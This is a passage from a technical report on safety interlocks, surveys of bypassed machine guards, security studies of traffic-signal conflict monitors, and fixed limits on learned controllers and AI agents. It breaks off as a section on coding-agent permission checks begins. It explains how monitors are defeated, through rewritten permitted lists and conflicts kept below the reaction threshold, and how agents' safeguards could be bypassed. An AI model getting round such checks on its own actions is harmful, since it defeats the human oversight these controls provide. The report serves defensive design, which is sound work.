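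The interlock enforced its rule against full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight throughout. The failure was one of Rushby's "faults of omission", in which a system withholds something necessary. On the hoist, switching everything off is nearly always safe, apart from cases like the frozen button. An aircraft's brakes have no such fail-safe state, because "off" is right in the air but wrong on the runway. An interlock that has to tell these two situations apart cannot be more reliable than its sensors.

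The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have let a crew deploy the spoilers or reversers at the wrong moment. Factory workers often improvise overrides that the manufacturer didn't provide.

### How many protective devices people disable

Most interlocks in factories are fitted to a door or guard and prevent the machine from running while it is open. Workers disable them by, for example, leaving a spare key in the switch or removing the switch from the door.

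Germany's workplace accident insurers recorded 676,690 non-fatal and 385 fatal accidents at machines from 1996 to 2000. Their accident records had no code for a disabled protective device, so they had no figures on how many of these accidents involved one. To get data on the problem, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) ran two surveys in the metalworking industry, reported in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, hosts the full report in German.

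For the first survey, 940 people completed a short questionnaire in 2004. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were employees and managers attending training courses. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were disabled some or all of the time. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), written by members of the same project, breaks this down into 14% disabled permanently and 23% temporarily. The respondents also thought that about a third of companies tolerated the practice, and that it caused almost a quarter of all workplace accidents.

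These figures are opinions, since nobody counted devices. Inspectors may remember the worst factories best, while safety specialists have some reason to make their own company look good. The specialists did give a lower figure, just under a third. The researchers believed their sample was representative, but they couldn't check because they hadn't collected the necessary details about companies, in order to protect anonymity.

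The second survey was more concrete because it collected real cases, and the inspectors could ask the operators about them. Inspectors on routine visits filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a disabled device or a worker told them about one, which produced 202 cases. The survey can't give the rate at which devices are disabled, because the inspectors recorded only machines where something was wrong. It probably also misses many software changes, which are harder to see than a taped switch.

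The best later survey comes from IFA, the German insurers' institute for occupational safety. *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that 840 safety specialists took part between late 2019 and summer 2022. They estimated that more than a quarter of machines were affected and that about 10,000 injuries a year resulted, some of them fatal. Participants volunteered through an open online call, which Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* carried, so people who had seen the problem may have been more likely to answer.

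The fall from 37% to "more than a quarter" does not necessarily show progress, because the first figure is a share of protective devices and the second is a share of machines, which usually have several devices. If every machine has four devices and each device has an independent 10% chance of being disabled, 34% of machines have at least one disabled device (1 − 0.9⁴). A press statement on DGUV's website about the 2006 study applies the 37% to machines, although the report applies it to devices.

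Both surveys are better evidence that the practice is widespread than of how widespread it is. They cover protective devices in general, most of which a worker can reach, and neither gives a figure for levers between contactors. Those levers are probably less likely to be tampered with, because they sit inside a closed cabinet and rarely get in anyone's way.

### Why people disable them

In the 2006 study, 43% of the reasons respondents gave were about time: faster work (22%), time or performance pressure (14%) and higher output (7%). People who disable a device also tend to see less danger in doing so. In the inspected cases, operators rated the added hazard lower than the inspectors did.

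Workers also seem to disable devices because the devices get in the way of particular jobs. Lüken and colleagues list the kinds of work for which people disable them. Fault-finding on the machine has 423 mentions and setting it up has 372, against 143 for automatic running. During fault-finding and setup, a worker often needs to watch the tool closely while it moves, and a closed guard blocks the view. Some machines couldn't be operated in certain modes unless somebody disabled a device. Such an interlock prevents a needed action, as the one at Warsaw did, but factory workers have time to get around it.

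DGUV's report also quotes the European standard of the time, EN 1088, which dealt mainly with the means of tampering. It required designers to prevent people from defeating an interlock "in a simple manner", by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a coin or a piece of sheet metal. A 2005 draft amendment added spare keys, screwdrivers and pliers to the list. A rule like this can slow tampering down, but it doesn't remove people's reason for doing it.

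KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, argued that the most important step was to reduce the incentive to disable safety devices. It noted that people often disabled them on newer machines too, frequently because the manufacturer had provided no safe way to set up the machine or find a fault.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard that replaced EN 1088, designers assess why workers might disable an interlock. For each operating mode, the designer checks whether workers can do their tasks with the interlock active, and whether disabling it would make the work faster, easier or more visible. If workers have a reason to disable the interlock, the designer should first try to change the machine, typically by adding a separate set-up mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open and only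 while the worker holds down a control.

If workers still have a motive to defeat the interlock, the second step is to make that harder. The designer can hide the switch, mount it out of reach, fasten it with screws that can't be removed, or use a coded switch that responds only to its matching part. The control system can also check whether the signals are plausible. If a machine has produced parts all day but the switch has never registered the unloading door opening, somebody has probably taped the switch.

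If an interlock on an AI agent regularly stops the agent from finishing useful work, the people who run the agent have much the same reason to bypass it as a machine setter has under time pressure. They may also have better access to the interlock, because the person who maintains the agent's software is often the one who could rewire or replace the hardware around the agent.

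## Security tests of traffic signals with hard-wired conflict monitors

Factory workers who disable an interlock have physical access to the machine. Someone who breaks into a controller over a network can only send commands, so the interlock stays in place. Security researchers have used traffic signals to test how much harm the remaining commands can do. In these signals, software switches the lights, and a separate conflict monitor compares them with a list of permitted combinations. In many roadside cabinets, soldered wires encode that list.

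### The controller, the monitor and the card

A draft security standard for signal cabinets, the ATC Cybersecurity Working Group's *System Requirements Specification (SyRS) for the Advanced Transportation Controller Cybersecurity Standard v01.03* (2026), describes the usual arrangement:

1. Sensors detect waiting and approaching vehicles.
2. The controller, a small rugged computer, decides which traffic may go and sends commands to a set of switches.
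3. The switches connect power to the red, yellow and green lights.
4. The monitor checks which lights are on and compares them with the permitted list.
5. If it finds a forbidden combination, it overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing.

The details come from NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), an older standard from the US association of electrical manufacturers. The monitor measures voltages at the terminals where the wires to the lights leave the cabinet, so it also catches conflicts caused by a short circuit, which Ammann's kernel misses. It performs the same check whether the commands come from a fixed timing plan, an intruder or a learned controller.

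Each stream of traffic has a channel on the monitor. A channel counts as active when its green, yellow or "walk" light has more than 25 volts on it. The monitor treats two active channels as conflicting unless someone has soldered a wire across the pair of holes for that combination on a removable circuit board called the programming card. A blank card permits no two streams together. If a technician forgets a wire or a joint breaks, the monitor trips needlessly but doesn't let a conflict through.

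The 2019 study *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure*, by Ning, Zhang and Remias, describes a card with 120 pairs of holes, the number of possible pairs among 16 channels (16 × 15 / 2).

A four-way crossing with separate left-turn signals has eight streams and 28 pairs. In NEMA's example, eight of these pairs get a wire. Suppose the main road runs north–south and people drive on the right. The permitted combinations for the main road are then:

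| | Northbound straight | Northbound left | Southbound straight | Southbound left | Any side-road stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Northbound straight** | – | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Northbound left** | yes | – | no | yes | no |
| **Southbound straight** | yes | no | – | yes | no |
| **Southbound left** | no | yes | yes | – | no |

The table lists four permitted pairs, and the side road has four more. The other 20 pairs have no wire. Two streams are enough to cause a collision, so the crossing needs only a list of pairs and no rule such as "at most two of three".

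### Prevention and detection

A lever between two contactors keeps the second one from closing, but a conflict monitor reacts only after both green lights have come on.

NEMA requires the monitor to trip if a conflict lasts 450 milliseconds or more, and not to trip if it lasts less than 200 milliseconds. In between, the monitor may do either. According to Ning and colleagues, the newer monitors in their study take 200 milliseconds to respond, and the lights start flashing up to 300 milliseconds later.

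The lower limit is probably there because switches never change at exactly the same instant, and a monitor that tripped at every tiny overlap would keep shutting the junction down.

The monitor therefore provides a weaker guarantee than the lever. An intact lever keeps the machine in a permitted state at every moment, while the monitor ensures only that no single conflict lasts longer than about half a second. This guarantee is also weaker than that of the monitors in Schneider's theory, which stop a program just before the forbidden step.

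Detecting a conflict can replace preventing it only where the harm takes longer than the monitor's reaction. Half a second is usually fast enough for traffic, because a driver waiting at a red light takes longer than that to notice a false green and start moving. Some risk remains, since a driver approaching at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in that time and might briefly stop braking. Half a second would be far too long for a reversing motor, because the short circuit does its damage as soon as both contactors close.

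Once a conflict trips the monitor, the monitor stays tripped until someone resets it, even if the power fails in the meantime. An intruder who commands conflicting greens can therefore cause at most one brief conflict before the controller loses control of the lights. NEMA also expects the cabinet's wiring to set the lights flashing if someone removes the monitor, and the monitor must respond to a failure of its own power as it would to a voltage fault elsewhere in the cabinet.

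### Taking over signals in Michigan

In 2014 a road agency in Michigan let a university team attack its traffic signals. The agency ran just under a hundred of them, spread so widely that it linked them by radio. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the radio links had no encryption and that the equipment still had its factory passwords. After connecting at one point, the team could send commands to any junction on the network. They demonstrated several attacks at a real T-junction.

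The team assumed that the attacker could not open a cabinet. Under that assumption, the monitor divided the possible attacks like this:

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| conflicting green or yellow lights | the monitor trips |
| a yellow or red light that is too short | the monitor trips |
| red in every direction | possible |
| very short green lights | possible |
| green lights along the attacker's own route | possible |
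| flashing lights until a technician arrives | possible |

Ghena and colleagues conclude that the danger "would have been far greater" without the monitors. That seems right, but the paper doesn't report how many times they commanded conflicting greens or how long each conflict lasted. The result for forbidden combinations depends partly on the monitor's known design, and they ran the field tests at a single junction.

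The remaining attacks all use permitted combinations of lights. Red in every direction is normal for a second or two between greens and becomes an attack only when it lasts longer. The monitor enforces minimum times for yellow and red, which guards against the missing-warning fault that Ammann's kernel also blocks, but it has no rule against a short green or a long red.

Subtler changes would be hard to notice. An attacker could shift the timing of neighbouring junctions so that traffic kept meeting red lights, and drivers would take it for ordinary bad planning. Ghena and colleagues cite a study by the city of Boston that found retiming 60 junctions in one district could save $1.2 million a year, so bad timing presumably wastes money on a similar scale.

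Engineers had designed the monitor for accidental faults, and according to the team, it stopped deliberate attacks only because the design was so conservative. In a full-body scanner that team member J. Alex Halderman had studied with other researchers, the controller's software could override the electronic safety controls. An attacker could trigger that override on purpose, though a natural fault would be unlikely to. The team therefore recommends isolating fail-safe circuits completely from any software in the controller. The proof about interlocks also assumed this isolation.

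### When the permitted list can be rewritten

Ning and colleagues examined the monitor and its list, which the Michigan study had taken as given. They worked with a municipality that had 750 signalled junctions, testing in its signal laboratory and on their own cabinet.

The two setups followed different standards. TS 2 uses the soldered card, while the 2006 ITS cabinet standard uses a memory key, a small chip in a plastic housing shaped like a house key. An engineer writes the permitted combinations to the key on a separate device and then plugs the key into the monitor.

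With access to the cabinet, the researchers changed the list on a memory key so that it permitted green in every direction at once. The test equipment then showed all green, and the monitor did not trip. As far as they knew, nobody had demonstrated this before. They reported their findings to the municipality, which fixed its vulnerable cabinets and warned neighbouring counties.

The monitor worked as designed. It compared the lights with its list of permitted combinations and found a match. In terms of the earlier proof, the hardware kept the lights within *P*, but somebody had put the wrong combinations into *P*.

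Both kinds of list depend on the cabinet door to keep intruders out. Ghena and colleagues accept that someone who opened the cabinet could remove the monitor's protection altogether. A soldered card still has some advantages over a memory key. Changing it takes a soldering iron, and a technician who knows the junction can check the wires by eye, whereas the key's contents cannot be seen without a reader. Those contents also reach the key through a computer and a configuration program, which anyone relying on the list has to trust as well. The equipment that Ning and colleagues examined did not check who was writing to the key.

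The growing number of channels is a likely reason for the change to memory. A TS 2 monitor covers 16 channels, an ITS monitor 28 and the newest type 32, according to the US Department of Transportation's training document *Understanding User Needs for Transportation Field Cabinet Systems Using ATC 5301 v02*. These make 120, 378 and 496 pairs of channels, respectively. A card with 496 pairs of holes would be large and easy to solder wrongly.

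The two studies differ on how well the cabinet door protects the monitor. Ghena and colleagues thought an intruder at a cabinet would be more likely to be detected, because cabinets are visible from the road and sometimes to cameras. In the municipality that Ning and colleagues studied, only 275 of the 750 junctions had cameras, one standard key opened every cabinet, and nobody was monitoring the door alarms. Other municipalities may be stricter, but the cabinets followed national standards that specify the same type of lock. The later study is better evidence because its researchers checked the locks, cameras and alarms.

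Ning and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no access to the cabinet. It relies on the monitor tolerating conflicts shorter than its reaction time. On their equipment, they produced conflicting greens without tripping the monitor. They argue that drivers would probably take the flickering lights for steady ones, but they didn't test this with drivers or on a street. Some monitors have an extra function that checks for repeated short signals, but it is meant to catch leaking switches and didn't stop the attack.

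This qualifies the Michigan result. Such a monitor rules out conflicts that last longer than its threshold, but an attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. A lever between two contactors has no threshold to exploit. A designer who has to use detection should therefore assume that the attacker knows the reaction time, and should build the detector to count a series of short violations as a violation.

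### The fail-safe state as a means of disruption

When the monitor trips, the lights flash. At the Michigan T-junction, the main road got flashing yellow and the side road flashing red. Elsewhere, every direction may get flashing red, and drivers have to work out who goes next. Flashing lights are much safer than conflicting greens, but the junction carries less traffic, and ambulances and fire engines may get stuck in the queue.

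An intruder can trigger this state deliberately by commanding a combination that the monitor forbids. Sending the command over the network takes moments, but a technician has to drive to the cabinet to reset the monitor. Ghena and colleagues point out that an attacker could disable signals faster than technicians could restore them. The agency's only remedy would be to cut the network connections between junctions.

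Ning and colleagues estimated the repair time for a related attack, in which ransomware locks the agency out of its own controllers. They tested the attack only in the municipality's laboratory, but in the field it could have reached 400 controllers, each of which would need a visit. At an hour per controller, ten qualified workers would need 40 hours. Their labour would cost $16,000 at $40 an hour, not counting the cost of the traffic jams. The hour per controller is an assumption, and the researchers note that the workers would be driving through the congestion caused by the attack.

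It can also take a long time for anyone to respond. The municipality told the researchers that it might take up to 64 hours to look into a network outage that began over a weekend. A flashing junction would probably get attention sooner, because drivers would report it.

Letting engineers reset a monitor remotely would shorten the disruption, but an intruder on the same network might then reset it too and cause another brief conflict after each reset. The NEMA standard requires a reset button on the front of the monitor. It also provides an electrical reset input, intended only to help with automatic testing.

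A blocking linkage doesn't have this weakness, because the motor keeps running and the forbidden command gains the attacker nothing. Cross-wired buttons stop the motor, but it can start again as soon as the conflict ends. The conflict monitor is the most disruptive of the three because a single forbidden command causes an outage that lasts until somebody visits the site.

Neither study measured accidents or delays at flashing junctions, so the harm from this kind of attack is uncertain. AI agents could cause the same problem wherever an interlock responds to a forbidden request by shutting down something people need. An agent that couldn't produce the forbidden state could still cause the shutdown, either on purpose or by repeating a mistake.

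### Cabinets in 2025 and 2026

U.S. agencies still buy both families of cabinet. A purchase specification from Louisiana's transport department (Louisiana DOTD, 2025) requires TS 2 cabinets that comply with the current edition of NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021). The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) recommends the newer ATC cabinet for all new installations and upgrades.

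California's *Transportation Electrical Equipment Specifications* (Caltrans, 2025) follows the newer standard and requires the supplier to leave a spare memory key for the monitor in a cabinet drawer. The spare presumably lets a technician restore the junction quickly if a key fails. It is less risky than a duplicate of a trapped key, because it weakens the exclusion only if the list stored on it is wrong, but the agency must keep both lists correct.

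Monitors have also become more connected. Older cabinets used separate wires between the parts. In newer ones, according to the ATC Cybersecurity Working Group, the monitor and the controller share a data link, over which the monitor reports the state of the lights. Some monitors also have their own network port, which the City of Mesa, Arizona, requires in its *Specification for Traffic Signal Cabinet Assemblies* (2019). Such a port could let engineers read a fault record without visiting the cabinet. The exclusion still holds only if no message can change the permitted list or clear a fault, and a buyer would have to test for both.

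Standards for these cabinets long included little about protection from attackers. When Ghena and colleagues reported their findings to the maker of the controllers, the company replied that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security." The 2026 draft is meant to correct this. ITE's *Cybersecurity for the Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Standards* attributes the urgency of this work to connected vehicles, which exchange data with roadside equipment.

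The draft's list of security needs includes control of physical access, protection for removable storage and an item titled "No Cabinet Monitor Bypass". The draft allows the permitted list to be stored on either a hardware card or a rewritable memory key. The working group has left some needs for a later version so it can publish a basic level of protection sooner. It doesn't assume that equipment already in the field can meet the requirements, and it advises agencies that want the protection to ask for the new standard by name when they buy.

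## Experiments and deployments with learned controllers behind fixed limits

Researchers have put learned controllers for robots, drones and traffic behind fixed limits comparable to the conflict monitor at a road junction. Some have measured how often the limits take effect and how much they reduce performance.

Learned controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error, mostly in a simulator. This training does not rule out harmful actions that score well.

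### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design pairs a learned controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in engineering and operations, traces the pattern to work by Sha in 2001.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a pendulum that has to balance upright. A motor swings a horizontal arm, and a pole pivots freely at the end of the arm. The learned controller is a small network with 769 adjustable numbers. It works with the simple controller like this:

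1. In advance, the engineers calculate the positions and speeds from which the simple controller can still rescue the pole.
2. During operation, a monitor combines the two angles and two speeds into a single number. It is 0 when everything is still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the region where rescue is certain.
3. As long as the number stays below 1, the network drives the motor.
4. If the number reaches 1, or the network's answer comes late, the monitor hands the motor to the simple controller.
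5. The network gets the motor back once the number has fallen below 0.1. The wide gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

The number is *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* lists the four measurements and *P* is a fixed table of 16 coefficients. In one recorded test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

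The design has a small gap, because a single bad command could carry the pole from inside the region to a point beyond rescue before the next check. A stricter monitor would check the predicted next position instead. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because computing time was limited, their region was a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also varied the pendulum model by 5% and sampled points on the edge of the region, and the simple controller could recover from all of them. They note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

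How often the reserve controller takes over depends on how cautiously engineers draw the region. Calculating it in advance takes little computing power but makes it smaller than necessary, while recalculating it during operation can overload a small computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two methods and uses several reserve controllers. In three runs, a reserve controller took over three times in all, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the sideways deviation stayed below the 1-metre limit. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

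The reserve controller has to be of a different kind from the main controller. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), duplicating a component leaves a system vulnerable to design faults that the copies share, and such faults are common in learned components. Three copies of the same network would probably all make the same mistake on the same image.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of a Simplex design as limiting the learned controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold. The design doesn't verify the learned controller.

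### Replacing an action or never offering it

A shield, also called a safety filter, checks every action and replaces any that are forbidden, usually with the nearest permitted one. The learned controller remains the active controller throughout.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses a safety filter for robots that share a floor. For each pair of robots, let *h* be the distance between them beyond a fixed safety margin. The filter lets *h* shrink no faster than α*h*, where α is a constant, so the robots slow down as they get closer and never reach the margin. For example, if α were 2 per second, two robots with a metre to spare could approach each other at up to 2 metres per second, but two with 10 centimetres to spare could approach at only 20 centimetres per second. If the proposed movements would break this rule, the filter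 calculates the smallest correction that satisfies it for every pair at once.

A learned controller with a short list of possible actions normally gives each one a probability and then picks one. Action masking sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the pick, so there is no forbidden choice to correct afterwards.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that software can calculate what to forbid in a small simulated world. Its examples are grid games in which a figure must reach a goal without slipping into lava. The software, called a shield, calculates the risk of every action in every position and blocks actions above a chosen threshold, here 1% or 0.1%. Figures trained with the shield committed few violations. Without it, training reached a reasonable score but violations continued throughout, so a good score did not indicate safe behaviour.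 A 1% threshold makes an accident unlikely, which is a weaker guarantee than mutual exclusion.

### The same limits in hardware

Most of these safeguards are programs. Nesti and colleagues isolated theirs from the network with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate parts. The network ran under Linux and the monitor under a small real-time operating system on the same chip. The Linux side couldn't reach the motor directly, so every command had to go through the side running the monitor, but this isolation depends on the hypervisor working.

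All three arrangements have hardware counterparts. A mask resembles a rotary switch that has one position for each permitted setting and none that selects two conflicting settings at once. A shield resembles the cross-wired buttons, which pass no current when both directions are pressed. A Simplex design could use a relay that disconnects the learned controller when a limit switch opens.

If the limit were in hardware, a message could not alter it and an overloaded computer could not delay it. Delay is a concern because, in 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle.

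Simple parts can enforce only simple rules. A relay can't combine two angles and two speeds. A limit switch could cut the motor at a fixed arm angle, but it would have to trip early enough to catch the fastest possible swing, so it would also interrupt many harmless slow ones. For rules that combine angles and speeds, the realistic choice is a separate small computer that the learned controller can't reprogram.

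### Traffic lights in Lemgo

The best direct comparison of a shield with a mask comes from a past project in Lemgo, a German town where engineers wanted a learned controller to run the traffic lights at a congested junction.

*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) simulates a junction using traffic counts from an afternoon rush hour. Once a second, the learned controller requests one of seven phases, each a combination of lights that traffic engineers consider safe. A separate logic unit, which the engineers wrote in commercial signal-planning software, checks whether the change is allowed. If pedestrians haven't had enough time to cross, for example, the unit keeps the current phase. The team planned to run this unit on the junction's roadside controller. The junction would still need a conflict monitor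 to catch wiring faults.

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared three versions. The first corrected illegal requests after the controller had made them, as a shield does. The second masked them, and the third masked them and also enforced some rules for drivers' comfort. They trained five controllers of each kind and ran each through ten simulated rush hours.

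| | Correction afterwards | Mask | Mask with comfort rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers stuck on a poor solution | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Score (closer to zero is better) | −749.1 | −707.1 | −749.6 |
| Queue of vehicles, metres | 55.0 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Pedestrian wait, seconds | 14.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |

The score, queue and wait are averages for the best three controllers of each kind. This makes the first version look better than it was, because it leaves out the two failures. Over all five controllers, its average score is about −963, against −721 for the plain mask. Masking probably helped because the controllers spent no training time on requests that would have had no effect.

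None of the versions could break the safety rules, so the comparison measures performance, not violations. The controllers still behaved in ways that were permitted but unwanted. Sometimes a controller turned the east–west lights red, held every direction at red for a few seconds, and then turned east–west green again because new cars had arrived. This may have been best for the score, but it was irritating for drivers. Forbidding this and similar sequences made the score about 6% worse.

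Pedestrians lost out in a similar way. The plain mask guaranteed them enough time to cross the road but did not limit how long they waited to start. The score gave their waiting time a quarter of the weight it gave vehicles' waiting time, and they waited about a third longer than under the first version.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter that prevents every violation and blocks nothing else doesn't reduce performance in the long run. Training eventually produces the best controller that the safety rules allow. The Lemgo results don't contradict this, because the comfort rules went beyond safety. But the proof assumes a perfect filter and training that continues indefinitely, while two of the five controllers in Lemgo got stuck when training ended. Practical filters also tend to be too cautious, like the pendulum's region, and a filter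 that blocks safe actions can reduce performance however long training lasts.

### A language model at a junction without lights

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) simulates a crossing without traffic lights. Self-driving vehicles announce where they are going as they near it. A large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gives each approach to the crossing one of three roles: go at full speed, give way, or share the crossing at reduced speed. Once a second, ordinary code turns these roles into a recommended speed for each vehicle.

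The model needs about 1.6 seconds to answer, so the system stores its answers and reuses them in similar situations. This makes the system fast enough, but a single wrong answer could affect many vehicles. In medium traffic, the system called the model about 19 times an hour and reused each answer about 85 times on average. The model scored 99.3% on a test of right-of-way decisions.

A separate collision monitor covers such errors. It divides the crossing into tiles and checks them at every step, without using the model or the stored answers. If two vehicles on conflicting paths are in the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres per second until the tile is clear.

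In medium traffic, the method's average delay was 22 seconds per vehicle, compared with 204 for fixed-time lights and 73 for the best of the other methods. In heavy traffic, its delay was 262 seconds, almost the same as the best alternative's 264.

Lakas and colleagues write that the monitor prevents collisions even when the model is wrong, but they don't report how often it intervened, and they didn't run the system without it. They measured delay, queues, fuel use and how well vehicles' preferences were met, but not collisions. The results therefore show that a language model can direct simulated traffic efficiently, but provide little evidence on whether the monitor works.

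It might not always be enough. It reacts only when both vehicles are already in the same tile, so, like a conflict monitor, it detects a conflict instead of preventing it. The checks come a second apart, and a 5-metre car at the speed limit passes over any given point in about 0.4 seconds, so two cars could presumably collide between checks. On a real road, the slowed vehicle would also have to receive and obey the instruction.

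The system also handles a missing answer badly. If the model doesn't reply within 30 seconds, every nearby approach gets the role "go at full speed". This never happened in the simulations, but it is close to the worst fail-safe state available, because it leaves the collision monitor as the only protection when part of the system has already failed.

### What happens when the limit goes away

A controller that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. If the controller commands a robot to drive straight at an obstacle and the filter changes this to a gentle swerve, the training procedure records a good result for the original command. Many different dangerous commands end in the same safe movement, so the score does little to discourage any of them.

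Gadipudi and colleagues tested this in simulation by training three robots behind a filter and then removing it. The robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, past four obstacles. With a standard training method, collisions occurred in 98.3% of test episodes. Every robot still reached its goal, so a developer who looked only at the task results would have missed the problem.

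The researchers then trained the controller only on the movements that the filter had let through, not on its own proposals. This greatly reduced collisions among three robots but not in a crowd. The filter had kept the robots so far apart that the training data contained no crowded near-collisions. So the researchers also generated thousands of artificial near-collisions, recorded what the filter would do in each, and trained the controller to do the same.

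| Training behind the filter | Collisions with 3 robots | Collisions with 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed movements | 8.0% | 100% |
| Executed movements and the filter's answers near collisions | 0% | 7.0% |
| The filter's answers only | 0% | 2.0% |

The percentages are the shares of episodes with at least one collision after the researchers removed the filter. The last method was the safest in a crowd, but 92.6% of its robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the method above it.

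Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that if a robot without a filter never exceeds the permitted closing speed by more than ν, it can intrude into the safety margin by at most ν/α, however long it runs. With α at 2 per second and an excess of 10 centimetres per second, the intrusion is at most 5 centimetres. The proof applies to robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with inertia, like those in the table, the researchers rely on measurements. They also flew small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

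This is strong evidence that dependence can occur and that better training can reduce it, at least for simulated robots. It doesn't justify removing the filter, because the results without one are still statistics from tests, and they got worse when the number of robots changed.

Other researchers accept the dependence and keep the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that it rarely has to override. The method requires the same filter in training and in use. *FAITH* (2026) reports that when the controller trained without the filter's corrections, it performed its task worse and was slightly less safe. Developers thus have a good reason to train controllers behind the filter they will use, but this training also creates the dependence.

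Both of these projects use learned filters. The filter in *FAITH* kept a newly trained controller safe in 99.98% of cases in one simulated environment and 100% in another. But a learned filter brings back the original problem, because nobody can read the rule in it.

Dependence on the safeguard does no harm while the safeguard works. It can cause harm if the safeguard breaks, if someone disables it, or if a company moves the controller to a machine that lacks it, as AECL did with software from the Therac-20. A developer can test for this dependence beforehand by switching the safeguard off in a simulator and counting the violations. The language model used as the controller at the junction without lights, however, had no chance to adapt to the collision monitor, because it was not trained for that task.

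### Guidance for aircraft, reactors and laboratories

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have begun to address learned components. According to *GURU*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration requires a development process with independent verification, as does a standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing. In its 2024 review of gaps in its rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models rather than learned ones in roles that matter for safety. *GURU* also notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

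These documents don't cover ordinary factory machines. *EN 60204-1* requires reversing contactors on those machines to be interlocked. The requirement applies to the electrical equipment, so replacing the program with a learned controller presumably doesn't relax it.

The most detailed advice on AI agents that operate physical equipment comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray laboratory near Chicago. Its staff use agents built on large language models to align instruments and take measurements. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such an agent as a "fallible operator" and never as a safety controller. Written instructions to the agent don't count as a safety boundary, because the model may misread or misapply them.

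Wherever possible, they want firmware or the instrument's control software to limit travel, speed and exposure, and to block "forbidden combinations of instrument states". Firmware is the program stored inside a device such as a motor drive. If neither can enforce the limits, they belong in the fixed code of the tools that the agent calls. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. They also recommend limiting how often an agent can send commands, which would help protect the contactor that wears out because a program keeps switching it.

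One of the laboratory's systems, an assistant called APEXA, uses something close to action masking. It divides the work among five agents, each with only the tools for its own job. The agent that moves motors, for example, has no tool for overwriting files. This protects against a confused agent, as long as the software that assigns the tools works correctly.

Du and colleagues also favour a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It lets the agent read a named set of values and change only those that its task requires. No software on the agent's side, including anything the agent writes or installs there, can lift this restriction. Of the paper's measures, the gateway is closest to the interlock in the earlier proof, although it is still a program.

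#### A lock that binds every client

Two programs that each behave correctly can still damage an instrument if both command it at once. Suppose an agent's software sets a lock in its own memory before it moves a motor, so that it can't start a second movement by accident. If a scientist at another computer commands the same motor through a different program, which doesn't check the lock, the motor receives both commands.

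The remedy is to put the lock where the two paths meet, in the control system or in the motor's own firmware. Du and colleagues want every program that can change the instrument's state to use one shared lock, and only the program that holds it may act. The lock should record its holder, let an operator revoke it, and expire safely if the holder crashes. A trapped key works the same way but can't expire, so if a worker leaves with it, the machine stays locked until someone finds the worker or fetches the spare.

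The laboratory has partly built such a lock. Many of its instruments run under a program called the Queue Server, which can carry out only one operation at a time. If an agent tries to move a motor during a measurement, the server rejects the request because the measurement occupies the only slot. The agent can still read the motor's position, because reading doesn't need the slot.

This protection covers only commands that go through the Queue Server. It can't detect an operator who turns the motor with the manual controls, or a second program that talks to the motor directly. The remote station bypassed the hoist's interlock in the same way.

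The tool that connects agents to the Queue Server has no approval step. Its designers left approval to the agent's own software so that each operator would see all requests in one place and under one policy. Du and colleagues point out that if that software has no approval step either, the agent will move hardware without review.

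## Field measurements of software permission checks on AI agents

The best public data on how well approval steps work comes from coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer. Most of this data is about Claude Code, and much of it comes from the product's maker, Anthropic.

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the underlying model, Claude, requests actions such as reading a file, changing a line or running the tests. Many of these are shell commands, lines of text that the operating system carries out. A shell command can do almost anything the developer's account can do, including deleting the project or uploading a password.

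### A person, a classifier or a sandbox

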